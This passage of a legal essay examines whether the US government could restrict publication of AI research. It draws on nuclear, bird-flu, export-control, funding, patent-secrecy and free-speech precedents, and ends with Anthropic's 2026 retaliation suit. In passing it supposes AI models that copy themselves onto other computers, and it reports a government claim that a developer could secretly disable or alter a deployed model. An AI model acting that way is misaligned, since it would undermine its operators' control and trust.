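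In September, before the Seventh Circuit ruled, a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter that described how the bomb worked. The government then abandoned the lawsuit. The Seventh Circuit's October 1 entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "DISMISSED". The Progressive published Morland's article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

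The government had kept the article out of print for about six months. By dropping the case, it also avoided the risk that an appeals court would rule against the born-secret rule, which is still law. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, although one that had would be unlikely to announce it.

### How much the case is worth as a precedent

Any lawyer defending secrecy for privately produced AI research would cite Warren, because he applied a secrecy law to a writer who had not stolen anything or broken a promise. He also rejected the argument that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague or too broad, at least as the government applied it to Morland.

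But the Progressive ruling no longer binds anyone. Mark and Scher write that it is not binding outside the jurisdiction of its original court, but this overstates its reach, because one federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges even in the same district. The ruling was also preliminary. Judge Warren had to decide, mostly from written statements, whether the government was likely to win, and no trial followed.

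The facts could hardly have favoured the government more. Everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, the secretaries of state and defense had both warned the court, and Congress had defined which information was restricted decades earlier. Warren still found the case difficult. He first offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate, and issued the injunction only when that failed. A government trying to suppress a paper on machine learning would have a much weaker case on nearly every point.

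### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher nevertheless see the Atomic Energy Act as a model. They suggest that Congress could authorize agencies to classify certain AI research, even if it comes from a university or private company. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

Mark and Scher acknowledge that this would be hard to defend. They expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint and to demand hard evidence under Stewart's test. In The Progressive, the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done in tests. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Models have since become more capable, so officials now have more evidence to show a judge, but evidence that a model is dangerous does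 not prove that a particular paper is dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear science is also imperfect. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower. Lower barriers strengthen the argument for secrecy, since a reader could use a new method on rented chips. But they also make secrecy harder to maintain, because more people can discover the method independently.

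Whether classification is a prior restraint depends on how the government enforces it. Mark and Scher point out that labeling a paper secret does not stop anyone from publishing it. Requiring officials to review a paper before publication is plainly a prior restraint, and so is a court order telling its author not to post it. A law that only punishes authors after they publish is not a prior restraint, and it is easier to defend. Justice White wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that he would have "no difficulty" upholding some convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction.

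If prosecutors charged the researcher under such a law, she would still have a strong defence, because the law would be content-based and face strict scrutiny. In Smith v. Daily Mail, decided in the same month as Warren's second opinion, the Supreme Court held that a state generally may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information unless the punishment serves a need "of the highest order". That rule would support the researcher's defence, since she obtained her results by doing the work herself.

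Prosecutors also have reason to hesitate, because a public trial can reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher say this is one reason prosecutions over nuclear Restricted Data are so rare. If judges instead suppressed AI papers in closed hearings, other researchers might not know what they were forbidden to write. White noted a similar problem in the Pentagon Papers case, where the disputed documents remained sealed, so a ruling for the government would have given other courts little guidance.

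### A recipe for an attack and a gain in efficiency

Suppose the government tries to stop the publication of two papers. The first gives tested instructions for breaking into one brand of hospital records system through a flaw the manufacturer has not yet fixed. The second describes a technique that lets anyone train a language model with 20% less computing power.

The instructions are fairly close to the troopship example. A criminal group could use them the evening it downloaded them, and a hospital that lost its records might have to turn patients away. The harm would depend on a criminal's decision to attack, just as the harm to the troopship would depend on an enemy's. To show that the harm would surely happen, the government would need evidence that criminals were already attacking hospitals, that the instructions worked and that they were not already circulating.

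With that evidence, the government would have a reasonable chance of getting a short and narrow order. The order could expire once hospitals had installed a fix. Until then, the author could announce that the system had a serious flaw without explaining how to exploit it, which would let hospitals take precautions.

The second paper would fail most of Stewart's test. It could hurt people only if a developer adopted the change and trained a dangerous model, and someone then misused that model or lost control of it. A hospital could use the same saving to train a model that helps doctors read scans. The danger is neither direct nor immediate, and nobody could say it will surely happen. The paper meets only the "irreparable" part of the test, because the author could not take the idea back.

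The government would have a stronger case under Warren's version of the test. He accepted that helping other countries work faster was a form of damage, and cheaper training would also help them do that. But Morland's article explained one weapon, while the efficiency paper would speed up harmless projects as much as dangerous ones. If courts treated any general speedup as irreparable damage, the government could suppress much of computer science.

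The researcher's own paper falls between these two. It explains how to train models that find flaws in software, so it is more clearly dangerous than a general saving, but a reader would still have to build the model and choose a target. Morland's article likewise offered a shortcut to people who still had much work left to do. She would probably win under Stewart's test, but she might lose before a judge who thought like Warren.

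### Small gains that add up

The efficiency paper could be more harmful in combination with others than alone. Suppose ten teams each publish a different method that cuts the computing power needed for training by 20%, and the savings multiply. Developers would then need about 11% of the original computing power (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). A training run that used to cost $100 million would cost about $11 million, which many more groups could afford.

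A judge who considers these papers one at a time would find no good reason to stop any of them. Each author could truthfully say that the other nine papers accounted for most of the drop in training cost. An order against one paper would achieve little, since the other nine would still bring the cost down to about $13 million. To keep training expensive, the government would have to suppress most of the ten, including papers by people who had never thought about weapons or hacking. Article VIII of the draft superintelligence treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes this approach by restricting efficiency improvements as a category.

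Legislatures often regulate cumulative harm by limiting every contributor. For example, they limit emissions from every factory because no single factory causes the smog. But Stewart's test concerns the effect of a single disclosure, so a government that can prove only the combined effect of many papers has not met it. Congress could make findings about the total danger, but it would still have to explain why a particular author should not publish.

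The history of the atomic bomb suggests the cumulative danger can be real. Mark and Scher quote an account of how American scientists, beginning with Leo Szilard in 1940, voluntarily withheld several papers. One reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The American result was a basic measurement with no immediate use as a weapon, so a judge applying Stewart's test in 1940 would almost certainly have allowed its publication.

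### When publication cannot be undone

People who want to classify AI research can answer that a court that waits for immediate danger may act too late. Once a method is public, neither the author nor the government can recall it, and a catastrophe might follow years after anyone could have prevented it. This argument relies on the disparity of risk that Warren described, and the Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files during the lawsuit.

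The Supreme Court once accepted a similar calculation in Dennis v. United States (1951), where the plurality asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified a restriction on speech. On that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would count as heavily as a thousand certain deaths. A government might then win by persuading a judge that a training method slightly increased the risk of a global disaster, without showing that the disaster was close.

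Dennis is a discouraging example because the Court used the formula to uphold the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It later adopted the stricter Brandenburg test for such advocacy. The formula can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough, and nobody knows how likely a paper on training efficiency is to cause one. Warren complained that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" had given him opposite opinions even about hydrogen bombs, which were much better understood.

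The argument from irreversible harm also assumes that an injunction would keep the information secret. The order against The Progressive did so for about six months. A delay of that length might be very valuable to hospitals waiting for a repair, but it would be worth much less for a general training method, because another laboratory might discover the method in that time, and an injunction against one author would not stop that laboratory from publishing it.

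## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers: limits by request, contract and funding

A government that cannot get a court order can still ask an author to leave something out. American officials made this request about two bird flu papers in 2011, and the authors and journals delayed publication for several months. Dutch officials also made one author, who worked in the Netherlands, apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript to an American journal.

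### Two experiments on ferrets

H5N1 influenza was devastating bird populations and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Those people had probably caught it from birds, since the virus did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between people. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each group altered the virus and tested it on ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza. Each group produced a version that spread between ferrets through the air.

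Knowing which mutations to watch for in birds might help health officials spot a dangerous strain earlier, but it could also help someone build one. Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises it on research that could be misused.

The board's first recommendation was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and sent the authors and editors what NIH (2011) called "non-binding" recommendations. Board members and others involved called this a first, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues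 agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing flu data if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be both lethal and airborne, and that the public health benefits would come slowly. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's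 in June.

The board's standard for withholding information was whether someone could directly misuse it to create a "significant and near-term risk", which partly resembled Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. But eighteen people who had read the same manuscript and heard from its author still disagreed about what the virus could do. A judge considering an injunction would have had to choose between their views, and could hardly have found that harm would "surely" follow, as Stewart's test required.

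### Why the request was lawful

A request does not abridge speech, because it leaves the decision to the speaker. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. The editors of *Science* could therefore have printed the full manuscript despite the request without violating any order.

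In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, the legal scholars John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin also concluded that forcing the journals to comply would usually have been an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to the news release *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012), they preferred a fair and transparent process run by research organisations.

NIH, which funded both projects, belongs to the department that made the request, so a virologist who hopes for another grant may not feel entirely free to refuse. The editors were less exposed to this pressure, and none of the accounts describes a threat to anyone's funding.

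### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a possible export of weapons technology. The Netherlands belongs to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport explained to parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) that the country carries out the group's agreements through the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods. That regulation requires a licence to export certain pathogens, including bird flu. Officials applied the regulation to the manuscript as well.

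Like the Wassenaar lists, the European rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, said in Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had at other times described it as a search for ways to prevent or treat bird flu, which sounds more like applied research. If Fouchier had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012 (CIDRAP News, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012).

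His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court anyway to challenge the requirement. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, relying partly on a United Nations Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges reasoned that the medical centre had nothing to sue about because it had already received its licence. They did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper.

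The government nevertheless considered its approach vindicated, and van der Bruggen said scientists generally assumed that they still needed licences. An author who wanted a ruling would have to sue before applying, and publication might be delayed for years. American courts, by contrast, sometimes let a speaker challenge a licensing scheme without first applying for a licence. They can also hear a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and would end too soon for a ruling each time.

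The underlying law also differs. Under the Dutch constitution, nobody needs prior permission to publish through the press, but courts may not review whether treaties and acts of parliament are constitutional. American courts can, as the Supreme Court did in *Reid v. Covert*. American export rules also exempt a manuscript that its author sends to a foreign journal for open publication. So although the Dutch case shows that a government can stretch a multilateral export regime to cover a manuscript, it is poor evidence that the United States could.

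### Secrecy agreements

People can sign away some of their freedom to publish. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him 6–3 in Snepp v. United States (1980), without hearing oral argument. It ordered him to hand over his profits and to submit future manuscripts.

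The ruling is harsh but limited. Snepp had to submit his book to the CIA, but that did not entitle the agency to censor all of it. Lower courts have held that the CIA cannot use such agreements to suppress unclassified information. The justices also stressed that Snepp had held a position of trust with access to secrets, unlike most people who write about intelligence.

A similar agreement could bind a government scientist who tests AI models or a contractor who works with classified training data. It would not bind a university researcher who has never worked for the government or seen its secrets, even if she independently discovers the same information.

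AI companies also have confidentiality agreements with their employees, which courts generally enforce as private contracts. These agreements can keep a training method secret for years, but the company can publish it whenever it likes. If Congress required companies to impose secrecy on their staff, the employees could reasonably argue that the restriction came from the government and that they had not freely agreed to it.

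### What the government can ask of the people it funds

The government has more freedom to limit research that it pays for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold rules that barred staff at federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding another. Clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes that they paid for themselves.

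In *Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the conditions the government can attach to funding, striking down a requirement that HIV and AIDS groups adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of six to two, distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The requirement was of the second kind, because an organisation that had to oppose prostitution to get federal money could not stay neutral on the subject in work it funded itself.

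Suppose a federal agency gives a professor a grant to improve hospital networks' defences. The agency can refuse to pay for building attack tools, because that only defines the project, but it probably cannot make her promise, as a condition of the grant, never to publish about attack tools she studies using a private donation.

It is less clear whether a funding contract can restrict publication of the funded work itself. An NIH contract for artificial heart research required Stanford University to get the government's approval before publishing preliminary results. In 1991, a few months after *Rust*, a federal trial judge held this requirement unconstitutional, partly because it applied to the researchers' speech about the project at all times, even when they spoke on their own behalf. The Supreme Court had said in *Rust* that the government has less room to control speech through funding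 at universities. Kraemer and Gostin thought it unclear whether prepublication review was a valid grant condition, but called it "arguably unconstitutional".

### The current policy on dangerous biology

Since 2012, federal policy has mostly tried to deal with dangerous experiments before anyone writes a paper. The latest policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaced a 2024 policy on July 20. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls into this category if it makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, such as by making it spread more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might qualify. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences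 money for up to five years.

The policy restricts publication much less. It suggests that journals consider extra review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and it requires authors to describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks. ASPR's summary of the same title (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. But the policy still leaves some room for pressure on publication. Safeguards that become a condition of funding may include warning publishers before submission and "other information sharing management", and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. If an agency used those phrases to block a paper, the author could cite the Stanford case.

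Institutions that take federal life sciences money must also report dangerous projects funded by others. This requirement reaches beyond the funded programme, as the rule in *Alliance for Open Society* did, but a court would probably be more tolerant of it because it concerns laboratory work and does not make anyone profess an opinion.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A funded scientist may therefore use AI to design a new virus, and the ban applies only if the proposal includes plans to make it. The White House is to convene a group to monitor such research. Many details are still missing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects that NIH had already flagged on hold until NIH issued guidance. That guidance was due in November, but none appears to have been published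 by early December.

An equivalent policy for AI would be fairly easy to defend in court. The government could stop funding research into, say, models that copy themselves onto other computers, and a professor who depended on federal grants would probably choose another subject. But a funding ban would have little effect on the companies that train the most capable models, because investors and customers pay for most of that work.

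### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to inventions made without government money. If officials decide that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it. Inventors can claim compensation under the act, but those who disclose the invention despite the order risk up to two years in prison.

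In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who wanted to patent an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the Invention Secrecy Act violates the First Amendment. The government can argue that inventors accept the risk of a secrecy order when they apply for a patent, but Davida had applied for exclusive rights to his device without agreeing to keep it secret.

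The act would apply to a start-up that files a patent application for a new training method before telling anyone else, but not to a company that keeps the method as a trade secret, because officials would have no application to read. A researcher can avoid the act even more simply by posting her paper before she applies for a patent. American law gives her a year after publication to apply, and by then a secrecy order would achieve very little.

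### When pressure becomes censorship

A voluntary commitment can cover any subject, including one that Congress could not regulate. But people can decline to join or change their minds. The 39 flu researchers ended their pause in January 2013, and the pause could not bind laboratories that had not signed.

Officials may be tempted to pressure people who could refuse a request. A Rhode Island commission did this in the 1950s by sending book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. In its notices, the commission thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited one distributor, Max Silverstein, to ask what he had done about the lists. Silverstein stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything and told the courts that it only gave advice. In Bantam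 Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was a system of informal censorship without any of the procedural protections that a formal system would need.

*NRA v. Vullo* applied the same principle to a regulator who never mentioned books or speech in her demands. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. Officials may still criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to do so. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's words and tone, whether she mentioned consequences, how the listener understood her, and her power over the listener. Such power makes a veiled threat easier to believe, though it does not make a request coercive by itself.

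On those criteria, the 2011 request to the flu researchers looks like persuasion. The health department described its advice as non-binding and published its reasons, and nobody is known to have mentioned future grants. The request would have looked more like coercion if an NIH official had called Kawaoka about the paper and then asked about his next funding application.

AI companies are more vulnerable to government pressure than virologists, since they may need export licences and often want government contracts. An official could ask several of them to pledge not to publish the weights of models that can carry out cyberattacks. She could also supply evidence of the danger and publicly criticise a company that refused, but she could not hint that refusing would delay its export licences. Because AI companies depend on the government in these ways, the promises Anthropic made in June 2026,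 when the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5, are hard to call voluntary. However, those promises mostly concerned security and reporting, and did not forbid the company to publish anything.

Even a strong claim of coercion may never reach a judge. The company under pressure may choose not to sue so that it stays on good terms with its regulator. Anyone else harmed, such as a researcher whose files a hosting site removes, has to show that the government caused the removal. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), a lawsuit over officials' pressure on social media companies, the Supreme Court held that the users and states that sued lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction, largely because they had not shown a clear enough link between the pressure and the platforms' decisions. The platforms had often made similar decisions for their own reasons.

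### An author with no contract and no grant

Suppose the researcher with the method for finding software flaws leaves her university and uses her savings to rent chips and finish the project. She has no security clearance or federal grant, does not want a patent and has signed no pledge, so none of these indirect routes applies to her. Officials could ask her not to publish, but she could refuse. If they asked a website to reject her files, she could post them on her own site.

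The biology policy has the same gap. According to its first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take "additional statutory action". After the flu controversy, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) listed stronger options for Congress, including federal review before publication and licences for researchers. Either would be subject to the law of prior restraint, which a request or a funding rule avoids.

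The gap matters less in virology than it would in AI. Someone who wants to alter H5N1 needs a high-containment laboratory, and many of the scientists who work in these laboratories rely on public money. Someone with a good idea about training AI models may need only a rented computer for a few weeks. The United States could promise other countries that it would not fund certain AI research, and keep that promise without silencing anyone, but it could not rely on the same methods to promise that no one in the country would publish such research.

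## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project and TikTok v. Garland: how far courts defer on national security

Congress would have to pass a law to stop an author who has no grant, contract or security clearance from publishing, and the government would then have to convince judges that her work was dangerous. Much of its evidence would be predictions about what criminals or foreign governments might do, which judges cannot easily check. The Supreme Court accepted such predictions in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which let the government punish people for teaching peaceful methods to terrorist groups, and in TikTok v. Garland (2025), which upheld a law that could have shut down TikTok in the United States.

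### What the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group the State Department has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. Support includes weapons and money, but also "training" and "expert advice or assistance". People can be guilty without wanting to help anyone commit violence, as long as they know that the group has been designated or engages in terrorism.

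The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations for relief. The PKK had been fighting the Turkish government for decades. Other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, negotiate a peace agreement and ask for aid after the 2004 tsunami. All the plaintiffs feared prosecution for this work, so they asked the courts to protect it.

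The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). But Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, first rejected the government's argument that the statute regulated only conduct and so needed to pass only the O'Brien test. The statute barred the plaintiffs from teaching a "specific skill" but let them teach general knowledge, so their guilt would depend on what they said. Roberts therefore applied a more demanding standard than O'Brien's, although he did not call it strict scrutiny.

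That part of the ruling would help the researcher. If Congress made it a crime to teach people how to train hacking models, the government could not avoid close review by describing teaching as conduct. The *Holder* plaintiffs lost their case even though the Court accepted this argument.

### Why the Court accepted the government's predictions

Roberts thought peaceful help could support violence indirectly. The PKK might open negotiations to buy time before its next attacks. It might obtain money by learning to petition the United Nations. Help from respected outsiders might also make it look more legitimate and attract recruits.

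The government had no evidence that these particular lessons would lead to an attack. Roberts relied on Congress's finding that such groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helps them commit more, and on a State Department affidavit supporting that finding. He thought demanding "hard proof" would be dangerous, because officials dealing with foreign threats often have to act on incomplete information.

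Chief Justice Roberts also gave weight to relations with allies. Turkey belongs to NATO, and he expected it to "react sharply" if Americans helped the PKK, even with peaceful projects. A government defending an AI treaty would surely quote this passage. It is much more favourable to the government than Boos v. Barry, in which the Court struck down a ban on critical signs outside embassies despite a similar worry about foreign reactions.

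The two cases are consistent because the foreign governments had different objections. Turkey would have complained that Americans were working with people who were attacking it, while the embassies objected to opinions that Americans expressed in their own capital. Releasing a dangerous model falls between these two situations. A treaty partner could reasonably fear physical harm, as Turkey did, but the American publisher would not be working with whoever caused it.

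### Independent speech and Breyer's dissent

The majority in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project limited its ruling to support given under a terrorist group's direction or in coordination with it, which is all the statute covers. Anyone may still argue for the PKK's cause, praise it in a newspaper or even join it. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could ban "independent speech", even if the government showed that the speech benefited terrorists, or that it could extend the material-support ban to domestic groups.

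A researcher who posted her paper for everyone would be speaking independently, even though some terrorists might download it. The government could answer that Chief Justice Roberts was thinking of political advocacy, not technical instructions, but he wrote more broadly and had just treated instruction as speech. If she privately taught her method to a designated terrorist group, the current material-support statute would probably cover her without a treaty.

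Justice Breyer, writing for three dissenters, accepted that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest but saw little connection between it and these lessons. Donated money can buy weapons, but learning to petition the United Nations does not obviously free up resources for violence. He also objected that the legitimacy argument had no clear limit, since independent praise can make a group look legitimate too. He wanted specific evidence of a connection, and would have read the statute to require that speakers know or intend that their help will further terrorism.

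The majority's limit reduces the practical danger that worried Breyer, but it does not explain why legitimacy should matter only when the speaker has coordinated with the group. Courts could face a similar difficulty with AI, because a paper is equally useful to an attacker whether the author sent it privately or posted it online.

### TikTok and its Chinese owner

By 2024 more than 170 million Americans used TikTok, a video app whose parent company, ByteDance, is based in China. Congress passed a law that barred American app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless ByteDance gave up control of it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued. In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, one week after oral argument and two days before the ban took effect.

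The unsigned opinion in TikTok v. Garland assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech enough to need First Amendment review. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what anyone said in a video. The Court accepted that the government had an important interest in keeping China from collecting sensitive data about Americans, including their contacts.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying. The Court thought the government's contrary prediction was a reasonable inference, even if China had not yet obtained users' data through the app. China had spent years collecting data about Americans, and its laws could require ByteDance to cooperate. Officials had also negotiated with ByteDance over a milder security agreement before deciding they could not rely on the company to keep it.

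The government also worried that China might secretly change which videos Americans saw. The Court did not have to decide whether that concern justified the law, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad that the majority had not relied on this concern. He pointed out that the same conduct can be called covert manipulation or editorial discretion. He also doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, but thought the law would survive a stricter one.

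The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling. TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of data it collected together justified treating it differently, and a law aimed at another speaker would need a separate analysis.

Congress could probably use the same reasoning against a Chinese-controlled chatbot that stored Americans' conversations. A ban on open-weight releases is a different kind of law, because the researcher could not make her weights legal by selling them, whereas TikTok could have kept showing every video under a new owner. A release ban would also stop Americans from receiving the weights, while the government's fear about TikTok was that Americans' data would reach China. TikTok v. Garland would still help the government show that it can act on a well-supported prediction without waiting for a disaster.

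### Instructions for murder and bombs

The Court has been much less willing to accept predictions of remote harm when the government wants to punish people for encouraging crime. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects advocacy short of incitement to imminent lawless action.

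A paper on training methods would be protected under that rule, since it doesn't urge anyone to act and a reader would need time to build the model. But a criminal who has already decided to act needs instructions more than encouragement, and courts have treated the two differently.

Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions, including its advice on preparing the gun, when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to inherit the boy's legal settlement. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

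Paladin conceded, only for its motion to dismiss the case, that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some would use the book to plan murders. The trial judge found that Brandenburg protected the book anyway. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), the Fourth Circuit disagreed and let the lawsuit proceed. Judge Luttig reasoned that Brandenburg protects abstract advocacy, but not detailed instructions that a publisher provides to help people kill. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

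The concession made the case unusually easy, although Luttig thought a jury could also have inferred the publisher's intent from the book and its marketing. He wrote that the First Amendment might protect ordinary publishers from liability based only on knowing, or being able to foresee, that someone could misuse the information.

Congress used a similar idea in 1999, when it added section 842(p) to the federal explosives law. That section makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction in either of two situations:

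- the speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence
- the speaker gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

The section carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors have used it against Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist who had served time in prison for arson. After a talk in San Diego in 2003, someone in the audience asked how he had made his firebomb, and he demonstrated with a plastic juice bottle. The jury could not agree on whether he had intended anyone to copy him. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day. His trial suggests that intent can be hard to prove even when a convicted arsonist shows an audience how he made a firebomb.

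### Whether a general paper or model fits

Section 842(p) would not cover the researcher's paper, because software that breaks into a hospital network is not one of the listed weapons. Congress could add cyberattacks to the list, but the intent requirement would still protect her, because she wants other scientists to check her method and hospitals to repair their systems. A prosecutor could show that she knew some readers might be criminals, but that knowledge is probably not enough under Luttig's reasoning.

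A paper that explained how to culture a deadly virus would come closer, since biological weapons are on the list. But even the 2012 bird flu papers would have been safe, because their purpose was to help health officials recognise dangerous strains.

A general AI model is even less like *Hit Man*. Its developer may not know which instructions it can give, and most people will use it for harmless work. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a case about civil liability for terrorism, the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack just by offering the group the same services as everyone else. The argument carries over easily to someone who posts weights for anyone to download, though the case was not a free speech ruling.

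Some models would be harder to defend. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised a chatbot, WormGPT, for writing fraudulent emails. A developer who trains a model for fraud and markets it to criminals resembles Paladin, and a court could use the advertisements as evidence of intent. A company that hosts a model might also read a customer's messages, learn that he is planning an attack and keep helping him. That would be closer to the second part of section 842(p) than publishing weights is, because the company would know about a particular person's plan.

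A law based on intent could therefore punish some of the worst conduct while leaving ordinary research alone. But it would be a poor way to carry out a treaty against dangerous releases, because other governments would want to stop a model that could attack their hospitals even if its developer meant well.

### Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War

The government invoked national security and won in both *Holder* and *TikTok*, but Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows that it can also lose badly when it makes that argument.

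American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department demanded a contract that would allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and that the department would designate it a "supply chain risk". Congress had created that label in a statute about adversaries who might sabotage sensitive military systems.

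On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). A company claiming retaliation must first show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

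The first stage was fairly easy because of what the officials themselves had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". According to an internal memorandum, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The security claim failed because the evidence did not support it. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, the official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with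 a future version. But it admitted that the technology was no riskier than other companies' AI models, which left only the claim that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

The government's behaviour also contradicted its claim. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin also found the measures far too broad for their stated purpose, because they covered agencies with no security role and private business unrelated to the military.

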